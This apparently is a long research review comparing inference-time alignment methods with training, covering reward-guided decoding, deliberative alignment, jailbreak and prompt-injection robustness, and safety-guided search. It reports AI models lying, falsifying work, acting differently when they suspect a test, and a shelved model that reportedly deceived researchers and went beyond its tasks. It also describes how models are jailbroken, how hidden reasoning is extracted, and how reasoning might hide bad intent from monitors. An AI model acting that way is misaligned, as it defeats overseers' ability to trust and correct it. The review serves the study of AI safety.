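| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on correct answers | 24.7 | 53.6 | 46.6 | 77.9 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand conversational examples | 50.1 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 59.0 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 55.8 | 73.2 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on reasoning and general data | 62.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
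| R1 | Reinforcement learning with mixed rewards, including preferences | 87.6 | 92.3 | 83.3 | 79.8 |

R1-Zero did very well on maths but poorly on tests judged by a model. Comparing Dev1 with Dev2 is more informative, because DeepSeek added little between them except reinforcement learning on reasoning. The AIME score rose by 15 points. Among the tests judged by a model, AlpacaEval rose by 5.7 points and Arena-Hard fell by 3.8. DeepSeek concludes that reinforcement learning on reasoning has only "limited influence on user preference-oriented benchmarks".

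The last training stage supplied 25.5 of the 37.5 points gained on AlpacaEval between Dev1 and R1. That stage mixed rule-based rewards for reasoning with learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, so the table can't isolate the effect of the preference rewards. But maths scores barely changed in the same stage, which suggests that more reasoning practice was not the main cause of the AlpacaEval gain.

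These results are strong evidence that learning to reason is not enough to do what the older methods were designed to do. They don't show whether reasoning helps once a model also has preference training. To find out, DeepSeek would have had to give the same preference training to a model that answers directly.

The preference labels for R1's helpfulness reward model came from a language model, DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair of answers four times with the order shuffled. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. The judging prompt followed the format of Arena-Hard, so part of the 17-point rise on that benchmark may reflect training towards its criteria. AlpacaEval uses a different prompt, but its judge is also a language model.

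DeepSeek kept the preference stage short to avoid reward hacking. Rules can check a sum, but a dependable reward for writing is hard to build, so DeepSeek calls scaling up reinforcement learning for tasks like writing an open challenge. R1 became good at maths through thousands of steps of optimisation, and Gao and colleagues' curves show that a learned reward model can't be trusted for that long. For preferences, reasoning models therefore still depend on the same imperfect scorers as best-of-N and ARGS.

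### When retraining is not an option

Training suits average preferences best, since a developer can train once and serve everyone. Individual preferences are harder to train for. One user may want blunt criticism of a cover letter while another wants encouragement, and nobody will run DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model for each user.

GenARM handles this with a separate reward model for each quality. Its sampling rule then has one factor for each reward model:

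probability(v) ∝ p(v | s) × π₁(v | s)^w₁ × π₂(v | s)^w₂

The weights w₁ and w₂ can change between requests. Xu and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, then asked models how to post a tweet that looks like it came from the president. A model trained only for helpfulness suggested using the president's photo, while one trained only for harmlessness refused. GenARM with equal weights warned about impersonation and suggested a parody account.

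Across many weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 judged GenARM's trade-offs to be better than those from averaging the parameters of two DPO models. GenARM's trade-offs were about as good as those from reinforcement learning, which needs a new training run for each weighting. The same 7-billion-parameter reward models could also guide a 65-billion-parameter base model that the team could not afford to train. This is the clearest case of decoding doing what ordinary training can't do at a reasonable price.

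*Alignment-Aware Decoding* describes three other methods. PAD builds a user's preferences, stated in words, into the reward. Amulet adapts to a user token by token without any training. DeRa imitates DPO with a different β, so a developer can try several strengths of alignment without retraining.

The methods need different kinds of access to the model, which limits where they can run. GenARM needs the base policy's token probabilities, and alignment-aware decoding needs token probabilities from the model both before and after DPO. A company that sells access to a closed model may not provide either. TPO needs only the ability to send prompts. QAlign needs a service that will continue a partly written answer, and Faria and Smith tested it only on open-weight models.

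All of these methods are also limited by the quality of their reward signal. Reward models are usually tested on how accurately they pick the preferred answer from a pair, but this accuracy only weakly predicts how well they will steer a model's output. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), summarising earlier studies, warns that high accuracy on familiar data does not ensure good results once a model optimises against the score. It adds that combining several reward models helps but still leaves blind spots.

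Khanov and colleagues' reward model picked the preferred answer 74.6% of the time, and Xu and colleagues used the same reward model in the tests where ARGS lost heavily to DPO. That accuracy was for comparing two finished answers, whereas ARGS uses the reward model to score unfinished ones, which is a different task. Best-of-N avoids this problem by scoring only finished answers, but it still did worse than voting in Faria and Smith's tests.

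Personal preferences make the scoring harder still. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a model can tell which answer suits a particular user. The best general-purpose model, Gemini-3-Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every domain. *Personalized RewardBench* finds that model size alone does not ensure success and argues for training aimed at individual tastes. If the scorer is wrong about a user a quarter of the time, strong guidance will often push towards answers that the user likes less.

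The obvious alternative is to put the preferences in the prompt and let a reasoning model work out how to satisfy them. This needs no reward model or access to probabilities, and a user can change the instructions at any time. Xu and colleagues didn't test this. They compared their method with two training methods, and their base models were early instruction-following models that did not reason at length.

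R1's results give some reason to expect prompting to work, but not because of its reasoning training. Following stated preferences is a form of instruction following, and R1 scored 83.3 on IFEval, far above R1-Zero's 46.6. However, the reasoning-focused stage of reinforcement learning raised the score only from 71.7 to 72.0. DeepSeek also found that including worked examples in the prompt consistently made R1 perform worse, and advises users to describe the problem directly. That may make personalisation harder, because people often find it easier to point to answers they liked than to explain why they liked them. A reward model can learn from those choices without an explanation.

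A fair test would give a reasoning model a written description of a user's preferences, give a guided decoder a reward model trained on the same user's choices, match their compute, and let the user judge the answers. If the reasoning model won, that would remove one of the best remaining arguments for reward-guided decoding. The Gemini-3-Flash result is a reason not to assume the reasoning model would win. However, that benchmark measures how well a model judges answers for a user, and a model might write for that user better than it judges.

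## Safety tests of models trained to reason about rules

Written safety rules, such as one against helping someone hide a crime, give a reasoning model something definite to reason about. Nobody can write a similar rule for what every user wants from a cover letter. OpenAI based the safety training of o1 and its successors on reasoning about written rules. *Deliberative alignment* (OpenAI, 2024) presents this approach as a remedy for two faults in ordinary safety training: earlier models had to answer at once, even in borderline cases, and they never read the rules, so they had to infer them from large sets of labelled examples.

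### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. The training then goes as follows:

1. OpenAI takes prompts sorted by type of risk, such as violence or extremism, and adds the relevant rules to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message.
2. The model reasons about the request with the rules in front of it, cites them in its chain of thought and writes an answer.
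3. A judge, which is another language model with access to the rules, scores the results. OpenAI keeps the good ones.
4. OpenAI removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the request, the chain of thought and the answer. The chain of thought still cites rules that the prompt no longer contains, so the model has to learn their content.
5. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model answers more prompts and the judge's scores serve as the reward.

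People write the rules, but they don't write any of the example reasoning or answers.

In OpenAI's illustration, a user sends a request in a simple letter-substitution code and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The model decodes it in its chain of thought and finds a question about how to take payments for an adult website without the police tracing them. It notes that running such a site may be legal, but that the user wants to evade the police. It then recalls the rule against helping with wrongdoing and refuses.

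BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI, explains that the judge in the last stage sees only the request and the final answer. If training punished the model for bad thoughts, the model might learn to leave them out of its chain of thought and act on them anyway. OpenAI had the same worry when it launched o1. It wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs of manipulation, and said it therefore could not train the chain of thought to comply with policy. The fine-tuning stage seems to conflict with that statement, because it teaches the model to write about policy in its chain of thought. A model may cite a rule because its training examples did, so the citation is weak evidence that the rule determined the answer.

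OpenAI also ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of the training to see what each contributes. According to the paper's introduction, reprinted in the Chinese blog post *LLMs之o3*, fine-tuning gave the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety, and reinforcement learning refined that reasoning. Both stages seem to matter, but measuring the value of the deliberation itself requires comparing the model with one that learns from the same requests and answers but replies without a chain of thought.

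### What training keeps from the older procedures

Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes deliberative alignment as constitutional AI plus chain of thought. Both methods train a model on answers it wrote with the help of written principles, but constitutional AI leaves out the critiques that led to those answers. A model trained with constitutional AI can advise against hacking a neighbour's wifi without recalling a principle or reasoning about the request. Deliberative alignment also trains on the reasoning, so the deployed model works through the rules again for each query. This takes more tokens, but it may help the model apply a rule to a request unlike any in its training data.

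OpenAI draws a similar contrast with Self-Refine, which follows a fixed sequence of steps and uses a model that never learned the safety rules needed for a good critique.

The first three steps of deliberative alignment are a form of inference-time alignment. The model reasons about rules in its prompt, and a scorer selects among the results. OpenAI runs this procedure while building the training data instead of for every user. The trained model does the reasoning on its own, without the scorer. Selection may still be useful after training, since *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that best-of-N made attacks on deliberatively aligned models less successful.

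### o1-preview against GPT-4o

OpenAI published safety scores for GPT-4o and o1-preview, the early version of o1. Several of the tests use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The table gives scores out of 100, and higher is better.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to standard harmful prompts | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Safe answers to jailbreaks and edge cases | 71.4 | 93.4 |
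| Jailbreaks collected from people | 77.0 | 96.0 |
| StrongREJECT jailbreaks | 22.0 | 84.0 |
| Answers harmless edge cases, OpenAI's own set | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| Answers harmless edge cases, XSTest | 92.4 | 97.6 |

GPT-4o already handled standard harmful prompts almost perfectly, so o1-preview had little room to improve. It improved much more on disguised and borderline requests, where unsafe answers fell from 28.6% with GPT-4o to 6.6% with o1-preview. The StrongREJECT score is especially demanding because it averages only the worst tenth of a model's responses to each harmful request, which approximates an attack by someone who knows which jailbreaks work best.

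The last two rows show tests for over-refusal. A model could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything, so these tests use requests that look dangerous but aren't. On XSTest, the share of these requests that the model failed to answer fell from 7.6% to 2.4%. OpenAI's new model was both safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that human trainers strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it on some natural language tasks, which inference-time alignment was also meant to improve.

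OpenAI credits the safety gains to teaching the model its rules and how to reason about them. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in general reasoning ability and in much of their other training. The choice of jailbreaks may also have helped o1-preview. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi points out that people had designed these jailbreaks for models that don't deliberate, and expects new ones aimed at o1's chain of thought.

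### The same model with more time to think

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, OpenAI researchers Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning by asking the same model for different amounts of it during attacks. They tested o1-preview and o1-mini without training them against these attacks or telling them what kind to expect. They also varied the attacker's resources, such as attack length or number of attempts.

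Many of the tasks had an obvious right answer. In one group, the model had to solve a maths problem while ignoring a marked part of the prompt that the attacker controlled. The attacker succeeded if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another task, the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions to output a particular word.

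With a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate on these tasks generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. There were some exceptions when the model reasoned very little. For example, when the attacker tried to make the model output seven times the correct answer, a little more reasoning at first made the attack more successful, probably because the model had been reasoning too little to do the multiplication.

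Results were much less clear for requests that might help someone cause harm. The researchers had a program rewrite each request up to 25 times, using feedback from earlier failures. The program needed only a few attempts to succeed, and letting the model reason longer made little difference. Often the program removed the harmful purpose and left a general question with legitimate uses. The grader compared the model's reply with the original harmful request, even though answering the rewritten question might not break any of OpenAI's rules.

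Zaremba and colleagues attribute this result to a mismatch between the grader and the model's policies rather than a failure of robustness. That is reasonable for many of these cases, but it also means the test can't show that the model was safe. If a policy doesn't specify how much detail is too much, thinking longer may not help the model find the answer.

More reasoning helped against the StrongREJECT jailbreaks, where the score rose almost steadily, and in a test with human attackers. In that test, forty red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can find weaknesses, attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful attacks at each level. The researchers then tried each successful attack at the other levels.

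| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Attacks from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. The three middle levels were nearly the same, and about one in five attacks from other levels still worked at the highest. Extra reasoning helped on realistic content rules, but it fell far short of the complete protection seen on some of the artificial tasks.

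Zaremba and colleagues list what a model needs in order to respond safely under attack:

- It must be able to tell its instructions apart from other text in the prompt.
- There must be rules that say what is allowed.
- The model must know those rules.
- It must be able to apply them to unfamiliar cases.

Zaremba and colleagues claim that extra test-time compute helps a model only with applying the rules. They compare the model to a judge, who may decide more reliably with more time but still has to work with the law as written. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the rules during training, and a longer chain of thought gives it more time to apply them.

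Training and thinking time also seem to reinforce each other. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra test-time compute adds more robustness to models that are already robust. It proposes that this compute helps most when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, so even light fine-tuning on attacked examples can increase the benefit of thinking longer. If this is right, results from a well-trained model such as o1 will overstate how much the same amount of thinking would help a poorly trained one.

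### Open models and exposed reasoning

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by outside researchers, tested whether the result held for models that anyone can download. The researchers used 12 reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including distilled versions of R1. They controlled the length of the reasoning with limits ranging from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached its limit, they made it answer at once, and if it tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" so that it would continue.

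QwQ-32B's success in ignoring prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a document the model is reading, rose from about 35% to 75% as its thinking limit increased. Its resistance to attempts to make it reveal a secret from its own instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. But more thinking made almost no difference on plainly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them whether it had 100 tokens or 16,000.

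Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for longer reasoning to help. Another likely reason is that the prompts for the other two tests stated the rule, for example by telling the model not to follow instructions found in the document. For harmful requests, a model had to rely on rules it had learned in training, and longer reasoning would not help if it had not learned which requests to refuse.

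These figures count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues checked the chain of thought for unsafe content, the trend reversed. The robustness of a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 fell on prompt injection from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. Its robustness fell by roughly 60% on secrets. The models' robustness generally fell by 20% to 40% on harmful requests.

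Their explanation is mostly arithmetic. If every token has at least a small chance p of revealing something unsafe, whatever came before it, then the chance of at least one such token in a chain of length L is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token independently has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing a secret, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. The final answer can leave out a secret that the model mentioned while thinking, but anyone who can read the whole chain of thought will still see it.

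The harm from unsafe text in a model's chain of thought depends on what the attacker wants. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually cares about the final output, so an unsafe passage that the model later rejects may do no harm. But a password or detailed dangerous instructions are as useful to an attacker in the chain of thought as in the final output. OpenAI hides o1's full chain of thought partly because it does not want users to see unaligned reasoning.

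Hiding the chain of thought is only a partial solution. In a red-teaming competition that Wu and colleagues cite, attackers extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Models that use tools can also act while they are still thinking. When Wu and colleagues let models write simulated tool calls inside their reasoning, Phi-4-reasoning's resistance to unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. This is only a preliminary warning because the models had no real built-in tools.

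A model trained with Constitutional AI avoids the problem if it answers directly, because it has no chain of thought to expose. In *More Thinking, Less Talking*, Wang, Tang and colleagues propose regaining some of that advantage by training safety reasoning into the weights, so that the model doesn't have to write it out. They also want to avoid the computation needed to generate the reasoning for each query. This would move safety training back towards what Anthropic did in 2022, but it gives up the extra thinking time that helped o1 on unfamiliar attacks.

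### Answer-Then-Check and the case for training

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* that prompting a model to reason about rules isn't enough to get the same benefit as training it to. They trained models to use a procedure called Answer-Then-Check, which resembles Self-Refine but takes place inside the chain of thought. The model first summarises the answer it would naturally give, then checks that summary against safety policies. It then either answers or refuses, and the user sees only this final response.

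Drafting an answer before reasoning about the rules can help expose a jailbreak that disguises the purpose of a request. A model may see nothing wrong with an elaborate fictional scenario, but the harmful content is much easier to recognise once the model starts planning its answer. Deliberative alignment, by contrast, has the model reason about the rules without requiring a draft first.

To create training data, Cao and colleagues used a model without safety training to answer harmful requests and another model to summarize those answers. A third model explained which policy each summary broke or, for harmless requests, why the answer was acceptable. The researchers included harmless requests written like jailbreaks so that a model could not learn to refuse everything that looked strange. After removing contradictory examples, they had 80,426 left.

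The trained models resisted jailbreaks better than 13 other defences while refusing fewer harmless requests. They could also reply supportively to someone who mentioned self-harm, whereas a separate filter on finished answers can only block an answer. Cao and colleagues conclude that inference-time strategies alone are not enough, because a model that hasn't learned the safety policies well cannot reliably check its answers against them.

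But the missing knowledge may not be large, since Cao and colleagues got comparable results from training on just 500 examples and on all 80,000. It is hard to teach a model a whole safety policy with so few examples, so the training may mostly teach it when and how to use what it already knows. In that case, a better prompt might recover more of the benefit than their conclusion implies.

*Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) tests whether a prompting method called ALIGN3 helps models follow the safety and behaviour rules for particular situations, such as giving health information. The method has a model consider both sets of rules and then revise its answer as a whole. The model did worst with none of these steps, better when it considered both sets of rules, and slightly better still when it also made the final revision. In a small check on health and biochemistry questions, the extra deliberation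 did not noticeably reduce factual accuracy for Qwen3-14B, which was already using its own reasoning mode.

The two findings are compatible. Cao and colleagues tested models under attack, using requests designed to interfere with the model's judgement, while *Reasoning over Boundaries* tests whether a model follows rules tailored to a situation. Prompting is also more useful when rules change often, as OpenAI expects its own policies to do. A hospital can add a new rule to a prompt in minutes, but a model that learned its rules through deliberative alignment needs new examples and more training before it can reliably recall a revised one.

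Answer-Then-Check can also expose harmful content when outsiders can read the chain of thought, because the model may begin by summarizing a harmful answer. Cao and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train a version, rewarding it for making both the summary and the final answer safe. They report that this version was substantially more robust overall, even though a safe summary in principle gives the check less to detect.

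### What safety reasoning costs

Safety training can make a model worse at other tasks. If it made a model much worse at mathematics or programming, few developers would accept that training in a product valued mainly for its reasoning.

Such a loss isn't inevitable. Cao and colleagues report that their models kept their general ability on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on MATH-500 and HumanEval. Letting a model think for longer also avoids the problem, because it doesn't change the weights. Zaremba and colleagues note that many defences make a model worse at ordinary tasks, whereas more reasoning tends to improve its performance overall.

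Longer reasoning takes more compute, even when a user asks something harmless. Cao and colleagues reduced this overhead by adding 1,000 examples of ordinary questions with direct answers to the training data. The model learned to skip the check on ordinary questions and became about as efficient on them as the original model, with similar safety. This works only if the model can tell which questions are safe to answer directly, and jailbreaks are meant to make dangerous questions look ordinary.

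### Agents that break their instructions

Most of these tests check whether a model will produce forbidden content. Models in late 2026 also carry out long tasks, where they can behave badly without writing anything that a content policy prohibits. For example, a model might lie about having run a test or use an account without permission.

thezvi thinks deliberative alignment works well for jailbreaks but would be frightening as a developer's main alignment strategy. If a model already shares its developer's aims, reasoning about the rules can help it avoid mistakes. If it doesn't, better reasoning could help it pursue the wrong aim while technically obeying the rules. An AI judge that misunderstands a rule could also pass on its mistake through training. BlueDot adds that the method can teach a model to follow rules but can't tell its developer which rules to choose.

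In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against covert actions, such as lying, falsifying work and hiding violations. The training greatly reduced such actions across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, but did not eliminate them. Part of the improvement probably came from the models recognising that they might be in a test. Hidden goals could also survive the training, and later training for other capabilities reduced the benefit somewhat.

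That last result is a serious problem for the claim that reasoning models now meet the goals of inference-time alignment. A developer can't teach a model the rules once and assume it will still follow them after months of training on harder tasks. An outside judge that checks each answer avoids this problem because the model's later training doesn't change the judge, although the judge may have other faults.

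OpenAI still finds it difficult to train models to behave safely. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the launch over safety concerns. During internal testing, the model reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

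This is strong evidence that better reasoning doesn't reliably improve alignment. It is weaker evidence about deliberative alignment, because we can't tell from a single shelved model whether reasoning about rules failed or training for independent work overrode it. To find out, OpenAI could repeat its internal tests on GPT-6.1 Astra at several levels of reasoning, and on versions saved before and after each stage of its training. If deception falls with more reasoning, the model has probably learned the rules but applies them poorly when its reasoning is short. If deception stays the same or rises, more reasoning won't fix it.

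## Safety tests of reward-guided search

A search guided by a separate safety scorer adds an outside check that a model lacks when it reasons about safety rules on its own. Researchers have tested such searches on ordinary chat models and on models already trained to reason about safety. Most of their tests measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer.

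### Why tree search did worse than best-of-N

*SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used search to defend Llama 3 8B, a chat model that answers without a long chain of thought, against a strong jailbreak. A small classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, served as the process reward model. With about 90 trillion operations (90 TFLOP) per request, best-of-N cut attack success to around 50%, beam search to about 70% and Monte Carlo tree search to about 80%.

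More exploration made the tree searches less efficient. When beam search considered four continuations at each point instead of two, attack success fell from 78.1% to 56.2%, but compute rose from 122 to 320 TFLOP. Looking two steps further ahead in Monte Carlo tree search lowered attack success from 90.6% to 87.5%. The reported rates fit a sample of 32 requests, so the drop from 90.6% to 87.5% amounts to one request.

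Tree search's main problem is that it calls the scorer for every continuation it considers, while best-of-N calls it only once for each finished answer. Even a scorer an eighth the size of the language model then uses much of the budget. Qiu and colleagues also point out that safety questions have no fixed answer, so a search can't use majority voting as it can in mathematics. That may explain why tree search does better in mathematics, but not why it lost to best-of-N here, since best-of-N couldn't use voting either.

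An ordinary process reward model gives one score per call, so comparing 40 possible next tokens takes 40 calls. The Saffron-1 method uses a "multifurcation" reward model that predicts a score for every token in the vocabulary at once, so beam search can compare all the likely next tokens after a single call.

To train this scorer, the team used Llama Guard to rate every prefix of the answers in an existing collection, which produced about four million labels. Each label covers only the token that came next in the answer, so the scorer has to generalise to the alternatives. Its scores are unreliable for tokens that never appear in the collection, so the search excludes them. The search also stores its calculations for shared prefixes to avoid repeating them for each branch.

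The table gives attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests, with the same compute for every defence.

| Defence | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Saffron-1 needed roughly 60 TFLOP to bring attack success down to about 40%, while the best rival needed 190. This is a gain in efficiency, but the defence is still weak, since a third of the attacks succeeded even with 64 partial answers in the beam. The answers were also at most 32 tokens long, so it is unclear whether a longer answer would stay safe. The defence works only where the developer controls decoding, because someone who downloads the model can leave out the search.

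### A safety budget for each answer

Search methods usually subtract a penalty for harm from the reward for helpfulness. If the penalty is fixed, a harmful answer can still score highest by being helpful enough. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each answer a limited safety budget.

The paper treats text generation as a constrained decision problem. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. A task cost measures how unhelpful the finished answer is, and a safety cost c_t measures the harm added at each step. The usual version of the problem minimises the average task cost while keeping the average total safety cost within a budget d. This requirement is loose because individual answers can exceed the budget. If d is 10, a model meets it when half its answers have a total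 safety cost of 0 and the other half have a total of 20.

Their method, InferenceGuard, makes the remaining budget z part of the state:

z₀ = d

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t)/γ

Here γ is a discount factor. If γ is 1, the formula subtracts each cost from the remaining budget. An answer that starts with a budget of 10 and incurs costs of 3 and 4 has 3 left, so a continuation that costs 5 would break the limit. The method gives any answer that exhausts its budget an infinite task cost. This turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one in which the best policy avoids such answers.

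The theorem says that if an optimal policy for the new problem has a finite expected cost, its answers stay within the budget "almost surely", which in mathematics means with probability one. It is almost a direct consequence of the infinite cost, because any positive chance of incurring that cost would make the average infinite. The assumptions therefore matter more than the conclusion:

- Safety costs are never negative, so an answer can't earn back budget it has used.
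- Some policy can stay within the budget for the prompt in question.
- The system finds the optimal policy.
- The cost function recognises harm correctly, if "within budget" is to mean "safe".

The program Ji and colleagues tested only approximates the optimal policy. It replaces infinity with a large number, samples blocks of text and keeps the best ones. A small network uses the language model's internal state to predict whether an unfinished answer will stay within budget and how helpful it will be.

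With the budget set at 10, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of answers within it on Alpaca-7B, an older chat model without safety training, and 100% on Beaver-7B, which already had such training. Almost 9% of Alpaca's answers therefore exceeded the budget, which would almost never happen with the ideal method. The same cost model guided the search and scored the results, so even the 100% shows only that the answers were within budget by that model's scores. InferenceGuard also earned the highest reward of any method on Beaver, so it avoided the usual loss of quality, whereas ARGS often stayed within budget by giving very short answers. Ji and colleagues did not test jailbreaks and leave them to future work.

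### Search on top of learned safety reasoning

These experiments show that search can make a chat model safer, but the performance claim is about models that have already learned to reason. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, tested one. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to analyse risks in several written steps, then used Monte Carlo tree search to find better reasoning for it to learn from. The search scored each finished answer by

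R = S·H + 2S

where H is helpfulness and S is safety, both from −1 to 1. A safe, helpful answer can score 3 and a safe but unhelpful refusal 1. An unsafe answer scores −1 if it is useless and −3 if it is detailed, so being helpful makes an unsafe answer worse.

After learning to reason about safety, the model scored 0.88 out of 1 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.73 for the best rival training method. The team then trained a process reward model on the same search trees and used it to guide the finished model's search, which raised the score to 0.94. Search closed about half of the remaining gap to a perfect score. This is evidence against the performance claim, although the model had only 8 billion parameters and had not been through the kind of large-scale reinforcement learning that produced R1.

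*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, from April 2026, has broader evidence from six small chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It taught them to reason about written safety policies by fine-tuning them on the reasoning of seven other models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, so some teachers were smaller than their students. It then sampled eight answers to each harmful request. Many requests that had produced an unsafe answer on one attempt got a safe answer more than half the time, which showed that the trained models could respond safely but did not do so consistently.

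The unsafe answers also resembled what the model had been before this training. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the trained model's list at the end of an answer, h_new, with the original model's list for the same answer, h_old:

similarity = (h_new · h_old) / (‖h_new‖ ‖h_old‖)

Similarity was higher for unsafe answers, which suggests that the old behaviour persisted despite the new reasoning. The selection rule therefore picks the least similar of eight answers. It needs no separate reward model, but the original model must process every candidate.

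Selection using the twelfth layer for every model and test reduced attack success by an average of 28.2%, 31.3% and 35.4% on three sets of jailbreaks. These are relative reductions, so a fall from 20% to 13% counts as a 35% reduction. After further reinforcement learning for safety, the reductions were 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%. The paper also reports larger gains from choosing the best layer for each model and test, but a developer could not know in advance which layer was best.

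Individual results varied widely around the averages. In one of the best cases, the attack success rate on StrongREJECT fell from 11.8% to 1.5% for a 14-billion-parameter model. The rate rose from 22.6% to 31.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model with a different teacher.

The rule also made ordinary answers less accurate, probably because it rewards differing from the original model even when that model is right. Average accuracy fell by 7.6% on grade-school maths and 11.4% on a subset of MMLU, again in relative terms. In the 14-billion-parameter example, MMLU accuracy fell from 59.8% to 43.4%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the loss as minimal. A real system could avoid some of this loss by applying the rule only to risky requests, if it could recognise them.

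Most of the other selection rules worked poorly. Choosing at random had almost no effect, and choosing the answer the model was most confident in raised attack success by 46% to 87%. This is a reason to be wary of using methods like power sampling for safety, since they also favour answers the model finds likely. The researchers did not compare their rule with a trained safety scorer or with a simple vote between refusing and answering.

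Selection added little protection against an attacker who adapted to the model's replies. Training the models to reason about the policies cut the attacker's success from 88% to 68% on one model and from 68% to 18% on another. Adding selection lowered the first figure to 66% and left the second at 18%. In this small test, training provided nearly all the protection, as the performance claim predicts. Selection still helped considerably on fixed sets of jailbreaks. The models were much smaller than o1 or o3 and had learned by imitating other models, so unsafe behaviour may remain more common in them after training than in a frontier model.

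### Steering only where the model is uncertain

Best-of-N can't help if all N answers are unsafe. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, from June 2026, therefore describes a method, GGRO, that changes the text while the model is writing it. GGRO measures the model's uncertainty at each token by the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of each possible next token. H is low when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. When H passes a threshold, GGRO uses the reward model's gradient, which estimates how the reward would change if a token changed, to choose a "nudging" token. The language model continues from there to the next uncertain point. GGRO tries up to eight versions of each passage and keeps the one with the highest reward.

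On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GGRO cut the success rate of a strong jailbreak from 54.0% to 26.2%, while best-of-64 cut it to 34.3%. In a separate test, the success rate was 38.0% when the same procedure ran without the gradient, so the nudges helped. This result is more convincing than InferenceGuard's because the model that judged safety was not the one that guided the search. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, the success rate fell only from 67.8% to 59.4%.

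GGRO refused 3.6% of harmless requests, compared with 0.4% for best-of-64 and 6.0% for the unguided model. It was faster than best-of-64 on long answers but slower on short ones, taking 252 minutes for 100 conversational prompts while best-of-64 took 201. Calling GGRO "lightweight" is therefore fair only for some tasks.

GGRO also lowered attack success on Qwen3-8B from 25% to 11%, while best-of-64 lowered it to 14%, a difference of three requests out of 100. Qwen3-8B can reason at length, but the safety experiments generally limited responses to 256 tokens, so this probably didn't test search on top of long reasoning.

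*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) instead guides one model with the token probabilities of a second, safety-trained model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the search and the second model's training each supplied about half of the gain, so some of the apparent success of decoding comes from training another model. A reduced version captured about 80% of the benefit with twice the usual compute, while the full version used about five times the usual amount.

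### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares search with longer reasoning at equal compute:

| Method | Model had learned to reason about safety? | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Saffron-1 | No | Other searches at equal compute |
| InferenceGuard | No | Other decoding methods |
| STAIR | Yes | Same model without search |
| Similarity-based selection | Yes | One answer, or other ways to choose among eight |
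| GGRO | No | Other decoding methods |

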